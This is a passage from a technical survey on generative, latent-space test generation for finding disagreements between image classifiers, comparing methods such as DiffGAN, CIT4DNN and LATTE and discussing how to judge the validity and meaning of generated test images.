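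The first pair of MNIST classifiers had accuracies of 99.26 and 99.50 percent and disagreed on 82 of the 10,000 test images. In three runs of three hours each, DiffGAN found between 10,077 and 10,839 disagreements, and DRfuzz found between 3,745 and 5,056. Averaged over eight pairs of classifiers, DiffGAN found about four times as many as DRfuzz, but after three hours the ratio was about 1.5 to 1 on two of the MNIST pairs and more than 8 to 1 on one of the CIFAR-10 pairs. Both programs' counts include some images that people cannot recognise.

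### Adapting the distribution of candidates

Reznik and colleagues use the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It draws each generation of candidates from a multidimensional normal distribution rather than breeding individual vectors. After scoring the candidates, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones, widens the distribution in directions where good candidates lay, and narrows it in others. Soon most candidates fall along combinations of latent entries that improve the score together, which a method that changes one entry at a time could easily miss.

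The search varies 130 numbers. The first 128 are BigGAN's noise input, and the other two set the weights of the two target classes, A and B. Reznik and colleagues divide these two numbers by 3 and apply a softmax, which converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. Because of the division, the two numbers must differ by about 6.6 before one class receives 90 percent of the weight, so small changes leave BigGAN with a mixture of both classes.

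Each run starts from random noise and equal class weights, and draws 22 candidates per generation. It ends after at most 500 generations, or earlier if the search stops making progress. A full run generates up to 11,000 images, and both classifiers must process each one. The final image comes from the centre of the last distribution. Reznik and colleagues planned 2,688 runs, or at most about 30 million images, for the 1,008 they showed to people. The search takes a lot of computation, but it works with any classifier that returns probabilities, including one available only over the internet. It also avoids a known weakness of gradient methods, which can fail on networks whose gradients are uninformative.

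CMA-ES does not itself limit the size of the noise numbers. BigGAN learned to make images from vectors of 128 standard normal numbers, whose lengths average about 11.3, with roughly 95 percent between 9.9 and 12.7. A search could improve its score by moving to a length of 30, where BigGAN has had no training and may produce distorted images. Any disagreement found there might reflect the generator's failure rather than anything a classifier would meet in practice. Reznik and colleagues therefore shorten every noise vector longer than 11.5 to exactly 11.5 before passing it to BigGAN. CMA-ES still uses the original vector, but beyond the limit only the vector's direction affects the image, so making it longer does not improve the score.

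This limit is fairly strict, since nearly four in ten of BigGAN's training vectors would have exceeded it. There is no lower limit, although very short vectors were also rare in training. Short vectors are probably less of a problem. Many GANs use a technique called truncation, which moves latent vectors towards their mean. According to *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), this makes the images more realistic but less diverse. Capping the length is likely to have a similar effect, protecting image quality but sometimes excluding unusual images that are still recognisable.

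### Following gradients through a diffusion model

Augustin and colleagues search a far larger space in DiG-IN. They use Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, which removes the noise in 25 steps. The method they chose for these steps adds no randomness beyond the starting noise, so the same inputs always give the same image, which allows a program to calculate how each input affects the score.

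The search changes the starting noise, the numerical encoding of the prompt, and the encoding of an empty prompt. The empty prompt matters because Stable Diffusion estimates the noise in the image twice at every step, once with the real prompt and once with the empty one. It then exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t, C_t) + w\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, t, C_t) - \epsilon(z_t, t, \varnothing_t)\big].$$

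Here z_t is the noisy image at step t in the autoencoder's compressed form, C_t is the encoded prompt, ∅_t is the encoded empty prompt, and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. Augustin and colleagues set w, the strength of the exaggeration, to 3. They also give each of the 25 steps its own copy of both encodings. The search can change each copy independently, so it can reach images that no written prompt describes.

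One round of the search consists of four operations:

1. Run all 25 denoising steps and decode the result into an image.
2. Run both classifiers on the 16 noisy crops of the image and average the scores.
3. Calculate the gradient of the average score with respect to every input.
4. Change the inputs slightly in the direction that improves the score, using Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks.

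The search takes only 15 such rounds. The step size for the encodings is 100 times that for the starting noise, which probably helps preserve the layout of the original image while its content changes.

Stable Diffusion encodes a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers, and the search varies about three million numbers in total. CMA-ES could not search that many, because its covariance matrix would have trillions of entries. A gradient gives the best direction for changing them all at once.

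Calculating a gradient takes a lot of memory, however, because a program normally stores the intermediate results of every layer on the way forward and uses them on the way back. Here the way forward includes 25 denoising steps with two noise estimates each, and the stored results do not fit on a graphics card. Augustin and colleagues solve this with gradient checkpointing, in which the program keeps only a few intermediate results, such as the noisy image between steps, and recalculates the rest on the way back. The gradient remains exact, but the program has to do more computation. Fifteen rounds with 50 noise estimates each make 750 estimates, and recalculation roughly doubles that number, not counting the work of calculating the gradients themselves. All this produces one image for one class and one ordered pair of classifiers. The method suits someone who wants to examine a few detailed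 photographs, but it would be slow for collecting thousands of disagreements.

### Covering combinations of latent values

A search guided by a score may keep returning to the same productive region. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) instead spreads its images systematically over the latent space of a variational autoencoder, without using the classifiers' outputs. The idea comes from combinatorial testing, which engineers use for software with many settings. Testing every combination of settings is usually impossible, but a much smaller set of tests can include every combination of any two or three settings.

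CIT4DNN divides each latent entry into intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, the boundaries for a standard normal entry are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Dola and colleagues give an example for MNIST with nine latent entries and 20 intervals for each. A complete test would need 20⁹ images, or 512 billion. If the tester requires only that every combination of intervals appear for every set of three entries, the minimum drops to 20³, or 8,000, although a real list of tests is somewhat longer. The program generates this list, picks a latent vector that matches each line, and decodes it into an image.

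The list depends only on the number of latent entries and intervals, so a tester can reuse it for another dataset. Swapping its columns gives a new list with the same coverage. In the MNIST example, these swaps can produce more than 360,000 versions of a single line.

Dola and colleagues can also restrict the list to rare images. As with BigGAN's noise, most latent vectors have a length close to the average, and much longer or shorter ones are rare. In the MNIST example, they chose lengths that fewer than one random vector in 10,000 would have. Finding such vectors by drawing at random would waste almost every draw, so CIT4DNN constructs them directly. If a chosen vector falls outside the required range, CIT4DNN moves it inside.

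In the CIT4DNN paper's own comparison with SINVAD, CIT4DNN covered nine times as many combinations, found 6.5 times as many faults and ran 90 times faster. For rare images it found 111 times as many faults. The difference in coverage is expected because only CIT4DNN aims for coverage. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) argues that CIT4DNN's images may fail to expose a model's weaknesses because it concentrates on rare inputs and does not target those weaknesses. Rare latent vectors also lie where the decoder has had the least training, which is why Reznik and colleagues cap the length of theirs. When two classifiers disagree on a strange digit from this region, the image may show a rare but genuine way of writing the digit, or it may just be a bad image.

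### Moving towards another class

Two more recent methods use images of other classes to choose a direction in latent space. The first, Mimicry, tests a single classifier (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, 2024). It uses StyleGAN, a GAN that converts its random input into an intermediate vector with several layers. In one version, StyleGAN2, the first three layers mainly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour.

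Mimicry generates an image and identifies the classifier's second most likely class for it. It then generates an example of that class and mixes the two intermediate vectors, with a separate mixing weight for each layer. An image of a car could thus take on the colours of a truck while keeping its own shape. A multi-objective optimiser adjusts the weights until the classifier's probabilities for the leading classes are nearly equal. This produces near-ties for one classifier, so a search for disagreements between classifiers would need a different objective. Controlling each layer separately would still be useful, because it could show whether a change in shape or in colour makes two classifiers disagree.

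LATTE, which Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced in June 2026, does without an optimiser. It takes a seed to which both classifiers give the same label, and an anchor, which is a real image from another class. It encodes both and moves part of the way from one to the other:

$$z = z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}}).$$

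The exploration degree, E, is normally 3, which moves the vector 30 percent of the way to the anchor. The autoencoder can decode only combinations of 512 learned codes, so LATTE replaces each part of the new vector with the nearest code before decoding the result. This keeps the image close to what the decoder has learned to produce. Each pair of seed and anchor yields one image, which LATTE never revises. With many anchors, LATTE explores many directions from the same seed.

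Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with SINVAD and CIT4DNN on pairs of classifiers for three datasets, and generated 10,000 images with each method. The next table gives the average number of disagreements over ten runs. It also gives the most disagreements that each pair could have on 10,000 test images given its test accuracy, which is the sum of the two classifiers' errors. For MNIST, for example, the accuracies are 99.04 and 98.67 percent, so the maximum is 96 + 133 = 229.

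| Dataset | Maximum on test images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 229 | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| FashionMNIST | 1,418 | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 826 | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

LATTE found the most disagreements on every dataset, and its disagreements involved a wider range of class pairs even when Duan and colleagues compared equal numbers from each method. All three methods took between 8 and 15 seconds for 10,000 images, not counting the time to train the generators. Dwyer also helped develop CIT4DNN, so the comparison with that program, at least, was probably fair.

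SINVAD probably did not search for disagreements in this comparison, since Duan and colleagues describe it as a method for testing a single model and checked for disagreements only after it had generated its images. Its low numbers are to be expected if those images lie near one classifier's decision boundary, because the other classifier may not be uncertain about them. Kang and colleagues had published a version of SINVAD whose score compares two networks during the search, but the table gives little evidence of how well that version would do. The programs also used different generators, and Duan and colleagues say that they compared complete systems, not search strategies alone.

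Two SVHN classifiers with accuracies near 96 percent disagree on half of LATTE's images, which is surprising. Some of these images may be ambiguous mixtures of two digits, and others may contain flaws from the autoencoder that affect one classifier more than the other. Running LATTE with E = 0, so that it only copies each seed, would show how many disagreements come from the copying. Duan and colleagues varied E from 1 to 5 and found that larger values produced more disagreements but also moved the images further from their seeds.

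They left Mimicry out of this comparison because it defines a failure by the output of one classifier. In a separate test, they counted how often an image received a different label from its seed. On one small MNIST network, LATTE averaged 2,982 such changes, Mimicry 2,451 and SINVAD 322, and Mimicry took about four times as long as LATTE. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because for another MNIST network Duan and colleagues report 2,875 changes in this comparison but more than 4,300 when they describe the effect of E at what appears to be the same setting.

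### What a count of finds measures

The number of disagreements a program finds between two classifiers depends on how long it keeps collecting them. If the classifiers disagree on one latent vector, they usually also disagree on the vectors immediately around it, so even a small region of disagreement contains a practically unlimited supply of images. Finding 200,000 disagreements for one pair of classifiers and 100,000 for another therefore doesn't show that the first pair differs more.

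DiffGAN's results show how unreliable comparing counts can be. The next table gives the average of three runs for each pair of classifiers that Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested.

| Pair and what differs | Disagreements on 10,000 test images | DiffGAN, 1 hour | DiffGAN, 3 hours | DRfuzz, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1: architecture | 82 | 5,028 | 10,518 | 4,563 |
| MNIST 2: training images | 95 | 4,340 | 7,089 | 4,773 |
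| MNIST 3: optimiser | 268 | 7,397 | 15,543 | 10,198 |
| MNIST 4: training settings | 112 | 5,643 | 13,388 | 3,596 |
| CIFAR-10 1: architecture | 1,993 | 80,842 | 198,807 | 63,663 |
| CIFAR-10 2: training images | 618 | 62,353 | 165,041 | 19,821 |
| CIFAR-10 3: optimiser | 959 | 66,080 | 213,774 | 33,396 |
| CIFAR-10 4: training settings | 1,750 | 74,530 | 227,665 | 63,154 |

After one hour, DiffGAN had found more disagreements for the first CIFAR-10 pair than for any other CIFAR-10 pair, but after three hours that pair ranked third. On MNIST, the fourth of the four pairs had the second-highest count after three hours with DiffGAN and the lowest with DRfuzz. The ranking of pairs depends on the program and how long it runs, so these counts don't measure how much two classifiers differ.

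The counts can also understate differences seen on the test set. The first CIFAR-10 pair disagreed on more than three times as many test images as the second, but DiffGAN's three-hour counts differ by only a fifth. This is probably because a guided search soon reaches regions where disagreements are common, even if those regions are small. From then on, the count depends mainly on how many images the program can process in an hour, which depends on the hardware and the size of the two networks.

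The percentage increases over the test set that Aghababaeyan and colleagues report are even less useful, because some do not match the counts. For the fourth CIFAR-10 pair, they list an increase of about 219,900 percent after three hours, but the counts give about 12,900 percent.

Changing the objective alone can have a large effect, as the trial with DiffGAN's two scores showed. The stopping rule also affects how many disagreements a search can report. The program that Tian and colleagues used on compressed networks moves to the next seed as soon as it finds a disagreement, so it reports at most one per seed. Reznik and colleagues instead continued until they had collected 1,008 images, a number they had set in advance.

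Counts are more informative when the number of separate attempts is fixed. Kang and colleagues ran 1,000 searches for each pair of digits on a single MNIST classifier and recorded how many turned one digit into the other. When they deliberately mixed up the training labels of 0 and 1, the success rate rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, while the error rate on ordinary test images changed only once the share was large. Measuring how often searches find a disagreement between two classifiers could likewise help compare several pairs of classifiers, if the generator, objective and search effort stayed the same. This rate would measure how easily a search finds a disagreement, not how often disagreements would occur in use.

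To estimate that frequency, a tester needs images that were not selected for causing disagreements. Images generated from random latent vectors give a rate for the generator's distribution, and images collected during use give one for the operating distribution. The first MNIST pair disagreed on 82 of the 10,000 test images, which gives an estimate of 0.82 percent for images like those. The roughly 10,000 disagreements that DiffGAN added in three hours do not change that estimate.

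## Whether the generated image is a valid test

A generator can make images that belong to no class, such as a squiggle that nobody would read as a digit. It can also be unable to make some images that the classifiers will be given in use, so no search of its latent space will find a disagreement on them. Anyone who looks through the results will notice the invalid images, but the missing ones are easy to overlook.

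### What counts as valid

Ordinary programs often reject input they cannot handle. A square root function, for example, can raise an error for a negative number. Image classifiers have no such check. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that an animal classifier returns the name of an animal even for a picture of a car. They consider an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's list.

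By this definition, an image can be valid without looking real, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may still clearly show a dog. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, where they say that stylised or cartoon-like images are arguably not valid tests even when the object is identifiable. The looser definition is enough to determine which of two classifiers is wrong about an image, but not whether either classifier would ever receive such an image.

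### Automatic filters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues apply DiffGAN's two filters to the disagreements only after the search ends, because running them in every generation would take too long. The search can therefore spend time on unrecognisable images, and its diversity score may even favour them, because an odd image differs from everything found so far.

The first filter is the GAN's discriminator, the network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. It needs no extra training, but it is an odd choice because the generator was trained to produce images that the discriminator would classify as real. The better that training went, the fewer of the generator's flaws the discriminator can detect. The discriminator is probably most useful when a search reaches latent vectors unlike those the generator was trained on.

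The second filter compares each generated image with the most similar real one, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two small patches x and y at the same position in the two images, the usual formula is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}.$$

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast), σ_xy is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The whole image's score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1. DiffGAN discards a generated image if its best match among the real images scores below 0.4.

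To set this threshold, Aghababaeyan and colleagues generated 1,000 images, labelled each one valid or invalid by hand, and compared the scores of the two groups. They did this for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that invalid images consistently scored below 40 percent. This suggests that the filter will catch invalid images, but it does not show how many valid ones also score below 40 percent. Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept that the filter may remove a few valid images.

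The SSIM check is most likely to reject valid images that least resemble any real image in the collection, such as a digit in unusual handwriting. These rejections matter because testers generate images partly to get cases that the test set lacks. Even an ordinary digit can score lower if it sits a few pixels to one side, because SSIM compares patches at the same position. The check may also accept invalid images, such as a figure halfway between a 4 and a 9 that is similar enough to a real 4. On MNIST, a blank image may pass too, because most of a thin "1" is also black background.

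Other filters use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which reconstructs images well only if they resemble its training set. SelfOracle fits a statistical distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images, and the tester chooses a threshold that would reject, say, 1 percent of those images. DAIV also needs a set of images from outside the task, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets.

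Riccio and Tonella compared both programs with the judgements of 220 people and found 78 percent agreement. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the images were valid. If people accepted 80 percent of the images, a program that accepted every image would agree with them 80 percent of the time. The two programs had trouble with complex datasets, and with simple images that differed from the original dataset but that people could still read. They may also accept too many invalid images from a latent search, because one autoencoder can probably reproduce images generated by another trained on the same data.

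### What people saw in DiffGAN's images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also had people check the images made by DiffGAN and by DRfuzz, the program that alters seed images. For four pairs of MNIST classifiers and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers, they combined the images the classifiers disagreed on from three two-hour runs, removed exact duplicates, and randomly sampled 364 to 384 images for each program and pair. Three evaluators judged the images without knowing which program had made them. On MNIST they were to reject blank images, random shapes, images with two digits, and even blends of two digits. An image counted as valid if at least two evaluators accepted it. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.70.

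The next table gives the percentage of valid images, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Pair | DiffGAN | DRfuzz |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 91 (88–94) | 82 (78–86) |
| MNIST 2 | 80 (76–83) | 79 (76–82) |
| MNIST 3 | 90 (87–93) | 81 (77–85) |
| MNIST 4 | 81 (77–85) | 75 (70–79) |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 78 (74–82) | 67 (62–71) |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 71 (66–75) | 58 (53–63) |

DiffGAN did better on most pairs, but there was almost no difference on the second MNIST pair. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000001 for the overall advantage. This p-value deserves little weight because they resampled each set of judgements 1,000 times and ran the test on the resampled percentages, so resampling more often could have made it as small as they liked. The intervals in the table are a better guide. The estimated totals of valid images are also unreliable. For the first MNIST pair, the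 total implies that DiffGAN found about 9,090 disagreements in two hours, but its three runs averaged 7,494.

The evaluators rejected 9 to 20 percent of DiffGAN's MNIST images and 22 to 29 percent of its CIFAR-10 images. The filters would have left almost no invalid images if they had worked as well here as on the 1,000 calibration images. They probably did worse because the calibration images came straight from the GAN, while a search for disagreements tends to find images that are hard to classify, including unrecognisable ones.

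A second check on MNIST found a much lower rejection rate. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took 1,200 disagreements per pair and program from one-hour runs and sent them to a professional labelling company, which gave each image a digit or marked it invalid. The company rejected only 3 to 34 of each 1,200 DiffGAN images, or less than 3 percent, and 21 to 121 of DRfuzz's. The shorter runs may explain part of the difference, but what the raters were asked to do probably matters more. Someone asked to name a digit will often choose "4" for a blend of 4 and 9, whereas the evaluators in the first check were told to reject it. A validity rate therefore means little unless the tester knows what the raters had to decide and how they treated ambiguous images.

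The same problem affects Kang and colleagues' evidence for SINVAD. They asked about 300 people per dataset to rate, from 1 to 5, how much an image resembled each of two classes, and added the two ratings. SINVAD's images averaged 6.12 on MNIST and 6.55 on a dataset of handwritten letters, compared with 6.24 and 6.44 for real test images. But a perfect 7, rated 5 for one class and 1 for the other, gets the same total as a blend rated 3 for both. The averages rule out static, which would score about 2. DiffGAN's evaluators might still have rejected many of the same images.

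### How validity varies with the generator

Riccio and Tonella tested five programs on three classification tasks. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. SINVAD and a program called Feature Perturbations work inside a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws digits as curves and moves the curves' control points. The automatic validators accepted 84 percent of all the images, but the images did not always keep the seed's label.

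In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the generator by running the same genetic algorithm on a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. Each search started with an image that a single classifier labelled correctly and changed the latent vector until the label changed. Two of the 364 participants then judged each resulting image. The table shows how many images both judges accepted when the search took large steps.

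| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73 of 99 (74%) | 67 of 96 (70%) | 35 of 87 (40%) |
| SVHN house numbers | 26 of 66 (39%) | 30 of 83 (36%) | 22 of 95 (23%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 of 39 (31%) | 22 of 69 (32%) | 54 of 87 (62%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 of 14 (100%) | 71 of 85 (84%) | 82 of 87 (94%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 20 of 25 (80%) | 86 of 99 (87%) | 73 of 73 (100%) |

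The diffusion model, a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on each dataset, was the worst generator for digits and the best for CIFAR-10. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it adapted poorly from colour pictures to greyscale digits. The VAE's perfect score for teddy bears comes from only 14 images, because the classifier didn't recognise a teddy bear in the other 86 images the VAE started with. The ImageNet task was probably also easier to pass, since the judges could choose "another real-world object". The percentages are on the low side because an image counted as a failure when the two judges disagreed.

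Maryam and colleagues kept each latent vector within the range of values seen in training, and they found in preliminary trials that this was essential for validity. This restriction serves the same purpose as the limit on the length of BigGAN's noise vectors.

Of the VAE's 73 valid MNIST images, only 36 still showed the digit the search started from. In a test of one classifier, the other 37 are false alarms, because the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Such images can still be used to compare two classifiers, because that comparison does not depend on the starting image's label.

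### Trading variety for recognisable images

A tester can also make the generator more cautious with truncation. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* measures its effect in StyleGAN2, where a number ψ sets how far each intermediate latent vector w moves towards the average vector w̄:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w).$$

At ψ = 1 the vector stays where it is, and smaller values bring it closer to the average. For each setting, the study generated 25 images that made a classifier change its label. On MNIST, two assessors accepted 11 of the 25 without truncation (ψ = 1), 20 at ψ = 0.6, and 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 they accepted 13, 17 and 16. As ψ went from 1 to 0.6, the average perceptual distance between the accepted images, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.194 to 0.152 on MNIST and from 0.424 to 0.383 on CIFAR-10.

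With 25 images per setting, chance could easily explain the CIFAR-10 difference, though the MNIST difference is harder to attribute to chance. The assessors judged whether each image was a valid example of its *original* class, so a 4 that the search had turned into a clear 9 would have failed. The share of images that people could label was therefore probably higher than the share judged valid.

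An adaptive version applied only as much truncation as each image needed. On MNIST, this worked better than truncating everything. It produced 15 accepted images from 161 starting vectors, while the fixed setting of 0.6 took 455 to produce 20. The adaptive version's accepted images were also more varied, with an average distance of 0.252. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than using no truncation.

Weissl and colleagues' program, HyNeA, leaves a diffusion model unchanged and trains an added network separately for each image. The training pushes the classifier's output towards a chosen wrong label and penalises every change to the original generated image's pixels. People judged that 79 percent of HyNeA's ImageNet pictures still showed the original class, compared with 29 percent for Mimicry, which uses a GAN, and 46 percent for Maryam and colleagues' diffusion-based search. They rated realism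 at 0.75, 0.39 and 0.44 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These figures come from 20 people, whose agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.34), and the 46 percent is based on just four images. In Maryam and colleagues' own study, the same kind of search kept the original class in 109 of 160 images, or 68 percent. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large enough to take seriously, but part of it comes from staying close to the starting image, which limits how far a search can go to find something new.

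### Images that the generator cannot make

None of these checks can reveal what the generator leaves out. A tester can look for that by seeing whether the generator can reproduce real images. Kang and colleagues did this with ImageNet-32 photographs and a classifier for ten of the classes. The classifier labelled 67.4 percent of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 59.5 percent after a very deep VAE had encoded and decoded the photographs, and to 32.6 percent after a simple VAE had done so. The simple VAE had evidently lost much of what the classifier needed, and even the deep one lost some of it.

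This is only a rough measure of what a search can reach. The encoder gives one latent vector per photograph, and another vector might decode to a better copy. On the other hand, a copy can keep its correct label but lose whatever made the photograph unusual.

These losses affect unusual images more than typical ones. On MNIST, even VAEs with very small latent spaces reproduced typical digits well, but when Kang and colleagues encoded an oddly written 7, three of these VAEs returned a 3, a 9 and a 4. A search with such a generator could produce many ordinary 7s, but probably not that one. This is a particular problem for differential testing because two accurate classifiers mostly agree on ordinary digits, and a difference between them is most likely to matter on oddly written ones.

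On MNIST and FashionMNIST, accuracy on reconstructed images rose with the number of entries in the latent space and then levelled off. Above about ten entries, accuracy varied by no more than 10 percent, and it began to fall once the latent space had more entries than the image had pixels. For ImageNet-32, Kang and colleagues recommend a more complex VAE.

### Groups that stay rare

Kang and colleagues also warn that a generator reproduces imbalances in its training data. If a set of face photographs contains few people of a certain ethnicity or gender, a VAE trained on it will seldom produce such faces, and a search may miss cases where a classifier treats those people unfairly.

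Training reduces the average error over all images, so a group that makes up 1 percent of the data has little influence on what the generator learns, and its images may come out worse. The group also tends to occupy a small part of the latent space. If the generator copies the proportions of its training data, 10,000 random vectors will give about 100 images of that group. A guided search can concentrate on this region only after reaching it and finding a disagreement there.

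Measures that improve validity can make rare groups appear even less often in the generated images. Truncation moves every latent vector towards the average, and rare groups are likely to be far from it. An SSIM filter keeps a generated image only if it is similar enough to a real one, and rare groups have fewer real images to match. A tester who applies both may be left with mostly valid images that hardly include these groups.

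Another problem with GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator learns to make only some of the kinds of image in its training data. Aghababaeyan and colleagues rely on their altered training images and their choice of GAN to prevent it. But they chose the GAN by comparing its images with real ones overall, and the result of that comparison may hardly change if 1 percent of the real images have no counterpart among the generated ones. The altered images add only small variations, so if the original test set contains no trucks in snow, a GAN trained on it is unlikely to produce any.

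If a search finds no disagreements on a group, the tester should first count how many images of that group the search produced. If there were only a handful, the two classifiers may still disagree often on that group, and the tester needs real photographs of it or a generator trained on more such photographs.

### Disagreements about the generator's flaws

A generated image can be recognisable and still be a misleading test. Suppose one classifier relies on the texture of fur and another on the outline of the animal. A VAE that blurs fine detail could make the two disagree on hundreds of pictures of dogs, although they agree on nearly every sharp photograph. People would still recognise the dogs, but the decoder's blur would be causing the disagreements. If the classifiers will only receive sharp photographs, these disagreements are of little use in choosing between them.

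As with LATTE at E = 0, a tester could check for this by comparing how often the classifiers disagree on real images and on plain copies of them. This would be Kang and colleagues' reconstruction test with two classifiers instead of one. They did not run that version, so it is a suggestion rather than an established procedure.

The two classifiers in DiffGAN's first MNIST pair disagreed on 82 of 10,000 real test images. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that they disagreed on 300 of the generator's copies, and that 50 images were in both groups. Copying would then have created 250 disagreements and removed 32. The two numbers would be about equal if copying had only moved borderline images at random between agreement and disagreement. In this example, the generator would have caused five in six of the disagreements on the copies before any search began.

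Someone should then look at a sample of the 250 copies. If they show clean digits with slightly soft edges, the two classifiers differ in how they handle soft edges. If the decoder has turned an odd 7 into something between a 7 and a 9, the disagreement comes from lost content. In either case, a search that starts from seeds should exclude every seed whose plain copy already makes the classifiers disagree.

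A plain GAN has no encoder, so the tester must first search for the latent vector whose generated image is closest to each real image. If even the best match is poor, the generator probably cannot produce that real image.

The comparison covers only the parts of the latent space that the generator learned best, because that is where copies of real images lie. A search for disagreements may end far outside those parts, where the generated images can have worse flaws. If copying real images doesn't change how often the classifiers disagree, that is reassuring about generated images close to real ones, but a person still has to examine those from farther away.

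## When a disagreement is semantic

If two classifiers disagree about a picture of a church because one of them mistakes wet pavement for a fountain, a developer has learned something about that classifier. If they disagree about a grey smear, the developer has learned much less. Kang and colleagues wanted their search to find "meaningful semantic differences" between networks, but they did not define the phrase, and later papers on latent search have no standard definition either. The following four tests combine criteria from several papers:

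- **Recognition:** people recognise the image and agree on its label.
- **Label distance:** the two predicted labels differ in meaning.
- **Stability:** the disagreement survives small changes to the latent vector, and neither classifier is close to a tie.
- **Visible property:** something that people can see and name explains the disagreement.

A disagreement is semantic if it passes all four. One that fails may still matter to a developer, but for a different reason.

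### Recognition

An image can be valid without people agreeing on its label. Riccio and Tonella showed each image to two people, who chose one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit". An image counted as valid if both people chose some digit, so an image that one person called a 4 and the other a 9 could be valid.

Their percentages also exclude every image that one person labeled as a digit and the other rejected. Of the 100 house numbers that SINVAD generated, 90 percent counted as valid, but that figure excludes 26 split images, and both people accepted only 67. On ImageNet, the two people split over 10 of SINVAD's 20 images and both accepted 6. A tester who needs people to agree should count these splits as failures.

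Only 58 percent of SINVAD's valid MNIST images, and 9 percent of its valid house-number images, still showed the digit the search started from. A comparison of two classifiers can still use the images that show a different digit if people agree on the new label.

*I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared ImageNet classifiers on real photographs from Flickr, selecting those to which two classifiers gave very different labels. For each photograph, five volunteers judged separately whether it contained the object each classifier named. Both labels were correct for 32.9 percent of the photographs, exactly one for 53.5 percent, and neither for 13.6 percent. Both "guacamole" and "mortar" are correct, for example, for a picture of guacamole in a mortar. Volunteers who had to choose a single label could not have reported that both were correct.

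Golan and colleagues let people express even more by asking thirty of them to rate the probability that each of the ten digits was present in an image, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 percent. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so a person could rate two digits highly or rate every digit zero. In Reznik and colleagues' study, the ten people who judged each image could only choose one of two classes and mark the choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing".

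The tester must also decide how many matching answers count as agreement. If ten people choose between two labels at random, at least eight of them will choose the same one about 11 percent of the time, and at least nine will do so about 2 percent of the time. Eight matching answers out of ten are therefore weak evidence when there are only two options, but much stronger evidence when people can choose any of ten digits or reject the image.

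### Label distance

Mistaking a chihuahua for another breed of dog is a smaller error than mistaking it for a watermelon. To measure this difference, Wang and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. The distance between labels a and b is the sum of the weights along the shortest path P that connects them:

$$d_w(a,b) = \sum_{e \in P} w(e), \qquad w(e) \propto 2^{-l}.$$

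Each step e joins a category to a more specific one below it, and l is the level of the more general category, counting from 0 at the top. Steps near the top therefore have the largest weights.

Wang and colleagues give a distance of 0.0859 between "fountain" and "church", and 0.0037 between "drake" and "American coot", two water birds. Both values follow from WordNet's hierarchy if the weight is exactly 2⁻ˡ. A fountain is one step below "structure", which is on level 5. A church is three steps below it, by way of "building" and "place of worship". The distance is

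$$2^{-5} + (2^{-5} + 2^{-6} + 2^{-7}) = 0.0859.$$

The two birds meet at "aquatic bird", on level 10, and each is four steps below it:

$$2\,(2^{-10} + 2^{-11} + 2^{-12} + 2^{-13}) = 0.0037.$$

If every step counted equally, the birds would be eight steps apart and the two structures four, so the birds would seem less alike. With the weights, the birds are 23 times closer together than the structures are. The distance depends mostly on the most specific category the two labels share, and it roughly halves for each level further down that category is.

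Wang and colleagues caution that their measure "does not yet fully reflect human cognition of image label semantics". It also doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one can be closely related, but the developer of a foraging app would want to treat confusing them as a very serious error. The developer could replace WordNet with a table of penalties for each pair of labels. No measure is needed for handwritten digits, because any two digits mean different numbers.

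A large label distance doesn't show that either classifier is wrong, as the guacamole example illustrates. Selecting photographs with the greatest distance may even favour cases where neither is wrong, since two objects in the same picture often belong to unrelated categories. The two yes-or-no questions identify these cases.

### Stability

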